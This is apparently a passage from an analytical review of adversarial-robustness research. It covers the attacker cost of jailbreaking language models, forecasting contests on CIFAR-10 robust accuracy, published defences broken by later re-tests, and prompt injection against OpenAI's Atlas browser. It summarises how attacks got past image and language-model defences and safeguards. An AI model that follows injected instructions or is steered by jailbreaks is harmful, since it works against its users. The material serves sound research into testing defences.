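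FAR.AI describes the test as a minimum standard, and a model that withstands it may still be vulnerable. GPT-5.6 withstood this search, but experts broke its safeguards in other tests. The $14,200 is therefore the cost of one unsuccessful search, and a skilled attacker might succeed for less. Expert hours can also overstate the effort an attack requires, since someone else may know a faster method.

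### Comparing percentages with attacker costs

These studies measure different things, so a change in one unit can't be converted directly into another.

| Measure | What the tester fixes | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on images | Perturbation budget and attack | 100% |
| Attack success rate | Task and attack compute | 100% |
| Compute needed to attack | Task and success rate | None |
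| Expert time or search cost | Type of request, access and definition of success | None |

Under a worst-case measure, a model fails if any known attack defeats it. Both systems in AISI's first comparison would fail, although the second took about 40 times as long to break. That increase is still progress because it puts the attack beyond people with little time or skill. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. It also argues that delaying misuse gives society time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become widely available.

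On CIFAR-10, a percentage is more informative because the perturbation budget limits what the attacker can do. Stronger attacks have barely lowered the AutoAttack scores of the best adversarially trained networks, so more effort would probably help the attacker little. On the log-odds line for language models, the predicted success rate instead approaches 100% as attack compute grows, whether or not the model is defended, as long as the slope a is above zero. Adversarial training then only delays success, although the line may not hold far beyond the amounts of compute tested.

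The effort needed to break a system can also fall suddenly. The system that took ten minutes to break had a publicly known weakness, whereas the later system required a new jailbreak. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, others may be able to use it in minutes until the system's developer fixes the problem.

The image scaling exponents don't apply to language models. They describe how the loss falls with more parameters and training images against a fixed attack, whereas the constant a describes how attack success rises with the attacker's compute against a fixed model. The CIFAR-10 networks also received adversarial training from the start, while the language models received a small amount of it after extensive ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 formula has no term for inference-time compute.

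The ceiling near 90% doesn't apply to language models either. It arises on CIFAR-10 because some attacked images no longer show their labelled class. Howe and colleagues designed two of their tasks so that an attack could not change the correct answer, and checked samples from the others by hand. When the correct answer stays the same under attack, nothing in the data prevents a model from approaching 100%. People often disagree about which answers to misuse requests are acceptable, so measuring robustness better on those requests would first require clearer rules.

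## Forecasting contests on robust accuracy

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast progress in AI. For one question, forecasters predicted the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. They expected 70.4% for 2022, and the result was 66.6%. This seems to be the only crowd forecast of robust accuracy published together with its outcome.

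### How the contest worked

The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, and first-round entries closed at the end of September 2021. The four benchmarks were robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level) and Something Something v2 (video recognition). Two further questions were about computing power.

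Forecasters had to give a probability distribution over all possible scores. Hypermind usually pays them by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks 66% and 74% are equally likely would earn less on average by claiming to be sure of 70%.

The prizes were a small reward for reading the research on adversarial training. Each benchmark had $5,000 for all four years, and between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average participant could expect about $80 per benchmark. The prizes were also larger for later years. Only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 was for 2022, and an equal split among the six questions would have left $500 for robust accuracy that year, or about $8 per person.

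Another problem was that the interface limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, a participant who published his forecasts, wrote that he would have made all of them much wider. Some of the crowd's published distributions may therefore have been narrower than the forecasters' actual beliefs, which would make an unexpected result look more surprising than it was.

### The result for June 2022

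| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 49.8% | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | – | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 66.6% | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was the only result that fell short of the forecast, though it was still within the crowd's 90% credible interval, towards the lower end. The results for MATH and MMLU were outside their intervals.

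The CIFAR-10 record was still 66.58% when the question resolved. *Fixing Data Augmentation* had set it in March 2021, five months before the contest opened. The forecasters had expected a gain of 3.8 points in less than a year. A score at this level has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so random variation in the test images can't explain the miss.

The record score can drop only if someone finds a stronger attack on the leading network or an error in its evaluation. Otherwise, the lowest possible result was 66.6%. The crowd's median could have been right only if somebody set a new record in time. A good forecast therefore needed a separate estimate of the chance that nobody would. A single bell-shaped curve cannot represent that chance, because it spreads probability smoothly over the scores around its centre.

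Past records give a rough idea of how likely a year without progress was. At least five new records appeared between the start of 2019 and August 2021, or about 1.9 a year. If new records arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none during a time t is

$$P(\text{no new record})=e^{-\lambda t}$$

For the 0.9 years from the contest's opening to the end of June 2022, this gives a probability of about 18%. Counting from mid-2017, which includes a long wait before the first improvement, lowers the rate to 1.2 a year and raises the probability to about 33%. The outcome was somewhat unlikely, but a careful forecaster should have allowed for it.

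Later in 2021, generated images raised the best score without outside photographs by almost two points, to just below the overall record, so a question about that category would have shown progress. In early 2023, *Better Diffusion Models* reached 70.69%, so the record reached the level the crowd had expected for June 2022 about eight months late. Progress remained slow after that, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* still described the best robust accuracy in 2024 as barely above 70%.

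### The crowd against two simple rules

A forecast is more useful if it beats simple rules that anyone could apply without knowing the subject. One such rule is to assume no change, which gives 66.6% for every year. Another is to extend a straight line from 44.04% in mid-2017 through 66.58% in March 2021, which rises 6.1 points a year and gives 74.5% for June 2022.

In 2022 the no-change rule was exactly right, the crowd was 3.8 points too high and the line was 7.9 points too high. The crowd's forecast of 70.4% was almost exactly halfway between the two rules' forecasts, so it amounted to predicting that progress would slow to about half its previous pace.

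Their forecasts for the remaining years are harder to judge. Steinhardt scored only MATH and MMLU in 2023, and nobody seems to have published scores for the robustness questions of 2023, 2024 or 2025. The crowd's exact figures for those years are also hard to find. The next table therefore gives scores only for simple rules, newly calculated from the dated leaderboard record rather than taken from official contest results. The last column uses the midpoint between no change and the straight line to show how the crowd's 2022 approach would have performed if continued.

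| 30 June | Record | No change | Straight line from 2017 | Midpoint of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 66.58% | 66.6% | 74.5% | 70.5% |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 66.6% | 80.6% | 73.6% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 66.6% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| 2025 | 73.71% | 66.6% | 92.8% | 79.7% |
| Average error in points | | 4.6 | 12.5 | 3.9 |

The straight-line forecast gets worse every year. By 2025 it gives a robust accuracy of 92.8%, which would have been impossible for the network that held the record when the contest opened, because that network's clean accuracy was 92.23%.

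The no-change rule is easily the most accurate in 2022, but the midpoint is more accurate in each of the next three years. If the contest's robustness question had covered only 2022, the result would have suggested that expecting any progress was a mistake. The later years suggest that it was right to expect some progress, but at less than half the old pace. The crowd's forecasts for 2023 would have been more accurate than the no-change rule if they were between 66.6% and 74.8%. For 2024 and 2025, the upper limit was 80.8%.

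A line through the record scores of October 2020 and March 2021 would have done much better than any of these rules. The record rose by 0.70 points between those dates, or about 1.7 points a year. Extending that rate gives 68.7%, 70.4%, 72.1% and 73.8% for the four years, all within 2.2 points of the record. But the two scores are only five months apart, and in 2021 there was no strong reason to prefer this line to one through the whole record, so its success is mostly hindsight. It also shows how much a trend forecast depends on the starting date, even when everybody uses the same leaderboard.

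The outcomes for 2024 and 2025 also depend on which scores count. If MeanSparse's uncorrected AutoAttack score of 75.28% counted, a question could have resolved 1.6 points higher than the table shows. For 2025, an organiser might have had to decide whether to accept the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues measured themselves, if it appeared before the deadline. Neither choice would change how the three rules rank by average error, but a difference of this size would matter when scoring a narrow forecast distribution.

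### What is known about the forecasters' reasoning

Lifland expected slower progress than the crowd on every question about the speed of progress, including robust accuracy. He was right to do so for CIFAR-10, but it made him more wrong than the crowd on MATH and MMLU, where the crowd had already greatly underestimated progress. His success on robustness is therefore weak evidence of insight into adversarial training, because a general expectation of slow progress would have produced it too.

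The reasons he gave were mainly about other questions. He thought companies could not keep increasing their spending on large experiments at the same rate for long, and he considered MATH an extremely hard dataset. He later said his MATH forecast would very probably have missed even without the interface's limits. For MMLU, he put the chance that wider limits would have brought the result inside the 90% interval at 40%.

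Little is known about why other participants expected 70.4%. Lifland complained that the question pages contained almost no discussion, and he blamed the fixed prize pool, because sharing a good argument helped competitors win the money. Explanations would have shown whether participants had simply continued a trend or had expected a particular advance, such as better generated images, and got its timing wrong. The second error would be much less serious, because better generated images did produce the next record.

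To check whether the crowd was just unskilled or poorly motivated, Steinhardt paid a separate group of experienced forecasters about $2,500 to predict MATH performance in 2026, with no limits on the shape of their distributions. The 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the surprise on MATH. He reported no similar check for robust accuracy.

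Hypermind's forecasters had mixed results in 2023. The MATH result fell within their forecast range, but the MMLU result of 86.4% was far outside their forecast distribution. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had given that MMLU result reasonable odds a month earlier. A different crowd might also have done better on CIFAR-10 in 2022, so the miss may reflect who Hypermind's participants were as well as how predictable robustness is.

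### Other crowd forecasts

Metaculus has a much older question about robustness, *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* (2019), which concerns a far harder goal than a score on CIFAR-10. An unrestricted adversary usually means an attacker who has no perturbation budget and may use any picture that people can still recognise clearly. The question opened in March 2019 and is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2030.

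In August 2025, the median forecast among 78 forecasters was that the goal would be met on 21 September 2026. That date has passed, and no published result suggests that anyone has reached the goal. The best networks still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack, even when the attacker is limited to the usual small perturbation budget, and an unrestricted attacker has far more freedom.

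The forecast was out of date. A quarter of its probability was on dates before 18 August 2024, a year earlier, even though the question was still open. In December 2024, the median on Metaculus was 25 August 2026, based on 77 forecasters, and it moved by only 27 days over the next eight months, which passed without a solution. Most participants had probably not returned to update their answers.

A rough correction is to remove the dates that had passed by August 2025 and rescale the rest. If the probability was spread evenly between the published quartiles, about 37% of it was on past dates, and the median of the remainder falls in late 2028. This corrected median still comes from a small group of mostly inactive forecasters. They gave about 17% to dates after 2030, which the same correction raises to about 27%.

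In 2019 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, commissioned a tournament on Metaculus and Hypermind that produced a larger set of AI forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the Metaculus forecasts after 69 of the 111 questions had resolved clearly. The questions covered economic indicators, numbers of research papers, computing hardware and benchmark scores. Neither Prieto's description nor Open Philanthropy's list of themes mentions robustness, although one of the benchmark questions could have been about it.

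Across all questions, Prieto found no evidence that forecasters were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. By category, the forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing hardware and research papers. When a forecast was too high, the outcome fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. The CIFAR-10 forecast in Steinhardt's contest was also too high, but its error was less severe.

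Prieto also found that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site, where treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely would score zero. He found no strong evidence that longer-range forecasts did worse. This is somewhat surprising, but the horizons he compared were short, at under one year and about two years.

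More recent contests have focused more on capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey designed to track a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and then improve very quickly. CIFAR-10 robustness has little bearing on that scenario, and the leaderboard has been inactive since 2024, so a new contest on the same benchmark might draw few informed forecasters.

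### Do the results show that safety lags behind capabilities?

Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that robustness was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than forecast. He took this as a sign that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties advanced slowly. The results fit this reading but are very little evidence for it, because there were only four benchmarks and only one measured a safety property.

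If each result had been equally likely to fall above or below the forecast, independently of the others, there would have been a 25% chance that exactly one of the four fell short, and about a 6% chance that it was robustness. This is suggestive, but the contest could not separate safety from other differences between the benchmarks. Results were far above the forecasts on MATH and MMLU, which test language models, but within four points of the forecasts on Something Something v2 and CIFAR-10, which test computer vision. Faster improvement in language models than in vision models therefore explains the size of the misses better than a difference between capabilities and safety does.

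The timing of single papers also had a large effect. The 50.3% result on MATH appeared on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, and the best score before it was about 7%. If the question had resolved a day earlier, MATH would have fallen short of the 12.7% forecast, and robustness would not have been the only area to do so. The CIFAR-10 record would have matched its forecast if that question had resolved eight months later.

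The benchmarks also received different amounts of money and attention. Companies were building larger language models for commercial reasons, and progress on MATH and MMLU was partly a by-product. CIFAR-10 robustness improved mainly when academic or corporate researchers chose to work on it. AdvXL's 11-point gain on ImageNet in 2024 came from a much larger training run, which suggests that robustness progressed slowly partly because of low investment. That would still support Steinhardt's concern, since society could neglect safety research even if the technical problems were solvable, but underinvestment calls for a different response than a problem money cannot fix.

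Resolving the other three robustness questions would add less evidence than resolving three independent questions, because they all use the same leaderboard. The same network held the record in June 2024 and June 2025, and all the changes in the record between the four resolution dates came from two papers, one in early 2023 and one in April 2024. A stronger test of Steinhardt's reading would ask the same forecasters about many safety and capability benchmarks with similar funding, then compare the two groups. No published contest seems to have done this.

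## Researchers' own predictions and defence claims

Most researchers who have predicted how robust networks would become did so in a sentence of a paper or talk, without the number and date that contest forecasters give. Publishing a defence also implies a prediction that its score will hold under better attacks. Those predictions are easier to check because other researchers have attacked the same defences again.

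### "Within current reach"

Mądry and colleagues concluded in 2017 that their findings "give us hope that adversarially robust deep learning models may be within current reach". In their introduction, they wrote more confidently that "secure neural networks" were "within reach". They didn't define "robust", but they called their network for MNIST's handwritten digits "very robust" at 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack, and their 45.8% on CIFAR-10 "still far from satisfactory". They also wrote that further work in the same direction would lead to robust networks for CIFAR-10. By the standard of their MNIST result, that requires a score near 89%, and the highest reported since is 74.97%.

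Their narrower predictions were much more accurate. They correctly expected larger networks to raise the CIFAR-10 score. They also conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. To support this, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and it reached nearly the same loss every time. They then published their networks and invited others to attack them. By 2020, AutoAttack had lowered the networks' scores by only 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on MNIST. The most effective attack on the MNIST network was Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so the drop on MNIST doesn't contradict the conjecture.

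MNIST was a poor guide to harder datasets, probably because its pixels are almost all black or white. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reported its MNIST results separately from those on a harder dataset, but its general hope for "deep learning models" relied on the MNIST results. Even the MNIST success was disputed within a year. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) tested attacks under several norms and described the dataset as "far from being solved". It also set a stricter standard, that fooling a model should require large changes that make sense to a person.

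The hope for CIFAR-10 also depended on methods that nobody had yet invented. Much of the later gain came from the TRADES loss, unlabelled photographs and generated images, none of which Mądry and colleagues had proposed. Researchers developed these methods within a few years, but the score still fell well short of 89%.

### The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), Brown, Carlini and colleagues disagreed with the view that slow progress against small perturbations rules out progress against arbitrary images. They proposed a contest with a prize.

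Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* describes a contest to build a model that can tell birds from bicycles under attack. A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", but could abstain on at most 20% of a set of ordinary pictures. Attackers would get the model's full code and parameters and could submit any picture. They would break a defence by finding one picture that every human labeller calls a bicycle and the model confidently calls a bird. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize pool.

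Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted someone to beat a warm-up with three fixed attacks. An ordinary network trained on ImageNet got 92.2% right when the attack rotated or shifted the picture, but only 1.6% and 4.0% against the two attacks that changed pixels. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained network that scored 100% on all three.

The contest seems never to have opened. On the challenge's code page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the organisers reported that they were verifying the December 2019 entry and preparing to launch. In November 2025 the page still described the contest as upcoming and named no winner. Nobody appears to have won the prize, but this is weak evidence either way because nobody had a chance to. The warm-up result adds little, because Brown and colleagues had expected uninteresting defences,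 tailored to the three fixed attacks, to do well on it. To survive the real contest, a defence would have had to make no confident mistakes on any picture, and no known training method came close to that in 2018. Crowd forecasters on Metaculus later expected a similar goal to be met in 2026.

### Published scores that did not last

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, some altered the image at random, and some chained so many computations that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large.

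Attackers can get around each of these. They can replace a step that has no usable gradient with a smooth substitute, as in the later attack on MeanSparse. Against randomness, they can average the gradient over many random draws. For long chains of computation, Athalye and colleagues rewrote the problem in variables with usable gradients. Accuracy fell to 9% or less for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh. The remaining two defences used adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, in line with their claims. The other kept only 15%, even with perturbations limited to about half the usual size, so usable gradients don't guarantee high accuracy under attack.

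Designers then began to test more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team still broke all thirteen of the defences they selected, and found that most added no robustness. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss nearby. This is the defence that fell from 52.4% to 7.40% in the RobustBench paper.

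The AutoAttack re-test by Croce and Hein gives a better idea of how wrong a published score usually is, because it covers many more models. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models they list at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the median fall from the designers' own figure was 4.0 points. Sixteen models lost less than 6 points (one lost nothing), and the other nine lost more than 11. The designers seem to have made two different errors: some tested a robust network with a slightly weak attack, and others tested a fragile network with an attack that failed almost completely.

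A sceptical reader could have used clean accuracy to spot most of the large errors in advance. Nine of the 25 models had a clean accuracy above 89%, and eight of those nine lost more than 15 points. The exception was the network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra photographs. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a defence that seems to avoid this drop needs a good explanation, such as more data.

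Seven of the 25 models had reported higher scores than the network of Mądry and colleagues but did worse than it under AutoAttack. The highest claim was 68.7%, but that model scored 36.45% under AutoAttack. A forecaster who took 68.7% as the record in 2020 would have used a score that no network reached under AutoAttack until 2023.

Scores fell for all of the 49 deterministic models except one from Qin and colleagues. They had tested it using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Few designers test their defences that thoroughly. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, points out that someone who has spent six months on a defence has little reason to break it, since journals and conferences rarely want the negative result. He also blames a shortage of expert reviewers, with 50 to 100 defences submitted to each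 major conference.

### A defence from 2024 and its re-test

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, shows that these problems continued after AutoAttack. Their network looks at noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. They claimed that, without adversarial training, it reached 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, with clean accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10. When an attacker altered a blank picture to make the network classify it as "cat", cat-like features appeared, as they do with networks that really are robust.

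In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the released code and measured 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They then built a stronger attack from known techniques.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attack computed on a copy that simply averages the layers' answers | 32.6% |
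| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

The attack gained most from replacing the rule that combines the layers' answers, because that rule had been masking the gradient. Combining this attack with a separately developed one lowered accuracy slightly further, to 10.9%, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, but sampling error at these levels is a few points and can't explain a 50-point fall. They could not test the larger networks behind the 72% figure because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them, so that exact score remains unchecked, but there is little reason to trust it.

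The original version of the re-test also had an error, which Fort found. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's changes from the previous attack's output instead of from the original picture, which allowed changes up to ten times the budget. The corrected attack still succeeded, but until then the published evidence against the defence was as unreliable as the evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

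Language-model defences have done no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences against attempts to elicit harmful answers or slip hostile instructions into a model's input, and all 12 failed. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Many designers had tested only against a fixed list of old attacks, although image researchers had learned years earlier to distrust such tests.

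### How re-testers choose their targets

The failure rate in a re-test depends heavily on which defences the re-testers pick.

| Re-test | Defences | How they were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | Every defence at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof | 6 failed completely, 1 partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | One for each distinct idea, from three conferences | All 13 failed |
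| Croce and Hein, 2020 | 49 | Models that designers supplied or that could be retrained | 48 scored lower, 13 of them by more than 10 points |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | A range of techniques for language models | All 12 failed |

Athalye and colleagues came closest to a complete count. They left out only three papers, two with proofs and one that claimed no white-box robustness, so their result is a real failure rate for that conference. Tramèr and colleagues state that they fixed their list before attacking and reported every result. If their thirteen defences had been a random sample, and a share f of all defences would fail, the chance of thirteen failures in a row would be f¹³. For that chance to be at least 5%,

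$$f\ \geq\ 0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.79$$

so one could be fairly confident that at least 79% of defences would fail. But the sample wasn't random. Picking one defence for each idea probably excluded most variants of adversarial training, which are the ones that tend to survive. Croce and Hein included many such variants, and only 27% of their models lost more than 10 points. That is a looser definition of failure than a complete break, and the rate is still far lower. Their sample has a different bias, since some designers never replied or could not provide a model or code, and those defences may well have been weaker than average.

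The counts can't be added together either. Some defences, including k-Winners-Take-All, appear in more than one re-test, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote three of the four studies in the table as well as the re-test of *Ensemble everything everywhere*. Researchers who try to break a defence and fail also have less to publish, so the literature probably overstates how often attacks succeed. The type of defence is more useful to a forecaster than any overall rate. A new score from adversarial training will probably drop a few points when re-tested, while a similar score reported for a new idea without adversarial training is more likely to collapse.

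### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Pessimistic predictions deserve the same checks. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues mentioned findings suggesting that adversarial attacks might be "an inherent weakness" of deep learning. In 2018, Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved that adversarial examples are inevitable for certain kinds of data.

Arguments of this type rest on the fact that in a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region of reasonable size. For example, a picture might have 3,072 values, each black or white at random, and a classifier might label it by whether more than half are white. The number of white values is usually within about 28 of half the total (the standard deviation is √3,072/2), so changing about 28 values, less than 1% of them, is often enough to switch the label. No other way of dividing these pictures into two equal classes is much more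 robust.

Photographs are not spread evenly over all possible pictures, though, and nobody knows how closely they meet the conditions of the proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable. One certified network provably classifies 41.78% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly under every change within 8/255, so adversarial examples within that limit are avoidable for those images. They could still be unavoidable for some of the rest, but nobody can yet determine from theory or experiment how many.

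### Carlini's assessments

Carlini has commented on the field's progress more often than anyone else in this record, and he has not always been pessimistic. He helped write the 2018 challenge. In the slides for a 2019 workshop talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, he lists a series of conferences whose defences had failed and concludes that researchers had learned "less than I would have hoped". That August, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019), he wrote that most of several hundred proposed defences were "quickly broken". When he began the 2020 re-test, he expected to find that defences had "undeniably" improved, but he wrote afterwards that the answer "was no".

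His most checkable statement comes from *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk he seems to have given in 2024. He recalled that in 2020 the CIFAR-10 record under AutoAttack appeared to be rising in a straight line that pointed to about 90% "by now", but "We plateaued." The figures support his account. Extending the rise from 44.04% in 2017 to 59.53% in 2019 on a log-odds scale, which keeps a line from passing 100%, gives about 88% for mid-2024, when the record was 73.71%. Extending the line meant assuming that new methods would keep arriving as fast as they had in those two years.

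Carlini's word "plateaued" is a little too strong, since the record rose by 7.8 points from October 2020 to 2024. In the same talk he speaks of "very limited progress" after more than nine thousand papers, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but leaves out ImageNet, where AdvXL gained 11.4 points in one step. The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort, because so few of them trained on a large scale. Carlini gives adversarial training more credit in *The Adversarial Mind*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, where he puts typical accuracy under attack at 50% to 70% and calls that "much bigger than 0".

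In the same talk, Carlini predicted that the image field's history would repeat with language models, "but worse", because nobody would be able to tell whether a defence worked. The 2025 re-test supports his prediction that defences would fail, but he co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check. It is also some evidence against the rest of his forecast, because the re-testers reached a clear verdict on all 12 defences. However, one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, and the re-testers have not yet had to judge a defence that survived all their attacks.

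*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defence that combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness, which agrees with the scores on record. Its further claim that adversarial training "scales poorly with model size" and does not transfer to other kinds of attack is too sweeping for ImageNet. Adversarial training does require a lot of compute, but AdvXL, with about a billion parameters, also led by wide margins under two norms it had never trained on.

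### "Unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'"

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping that an AI system will follow them instead of its user's. In December 2025, OpenAI published *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, about its AI-powered browser. Fortune (2025) reported that the company compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But OpenAI was optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly could "materially reduce real-world risk over time", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*.

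No result so far can confirm a prediction that uses the word "ever". Refuting it would also be hard, because a defence that resists every known attack may still fail against the next one. OpenAI also stands to benefit from the comparison with scams. The Decoder objects that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to recognise scams but only the company can fix its own product. The more hopeful statement is easier to test, but it includes no measure of risk and no date. To check it, someone outside the company would have to give the same kind of attacker the same access and budget at regular intervals and record how often the attacks succeed.
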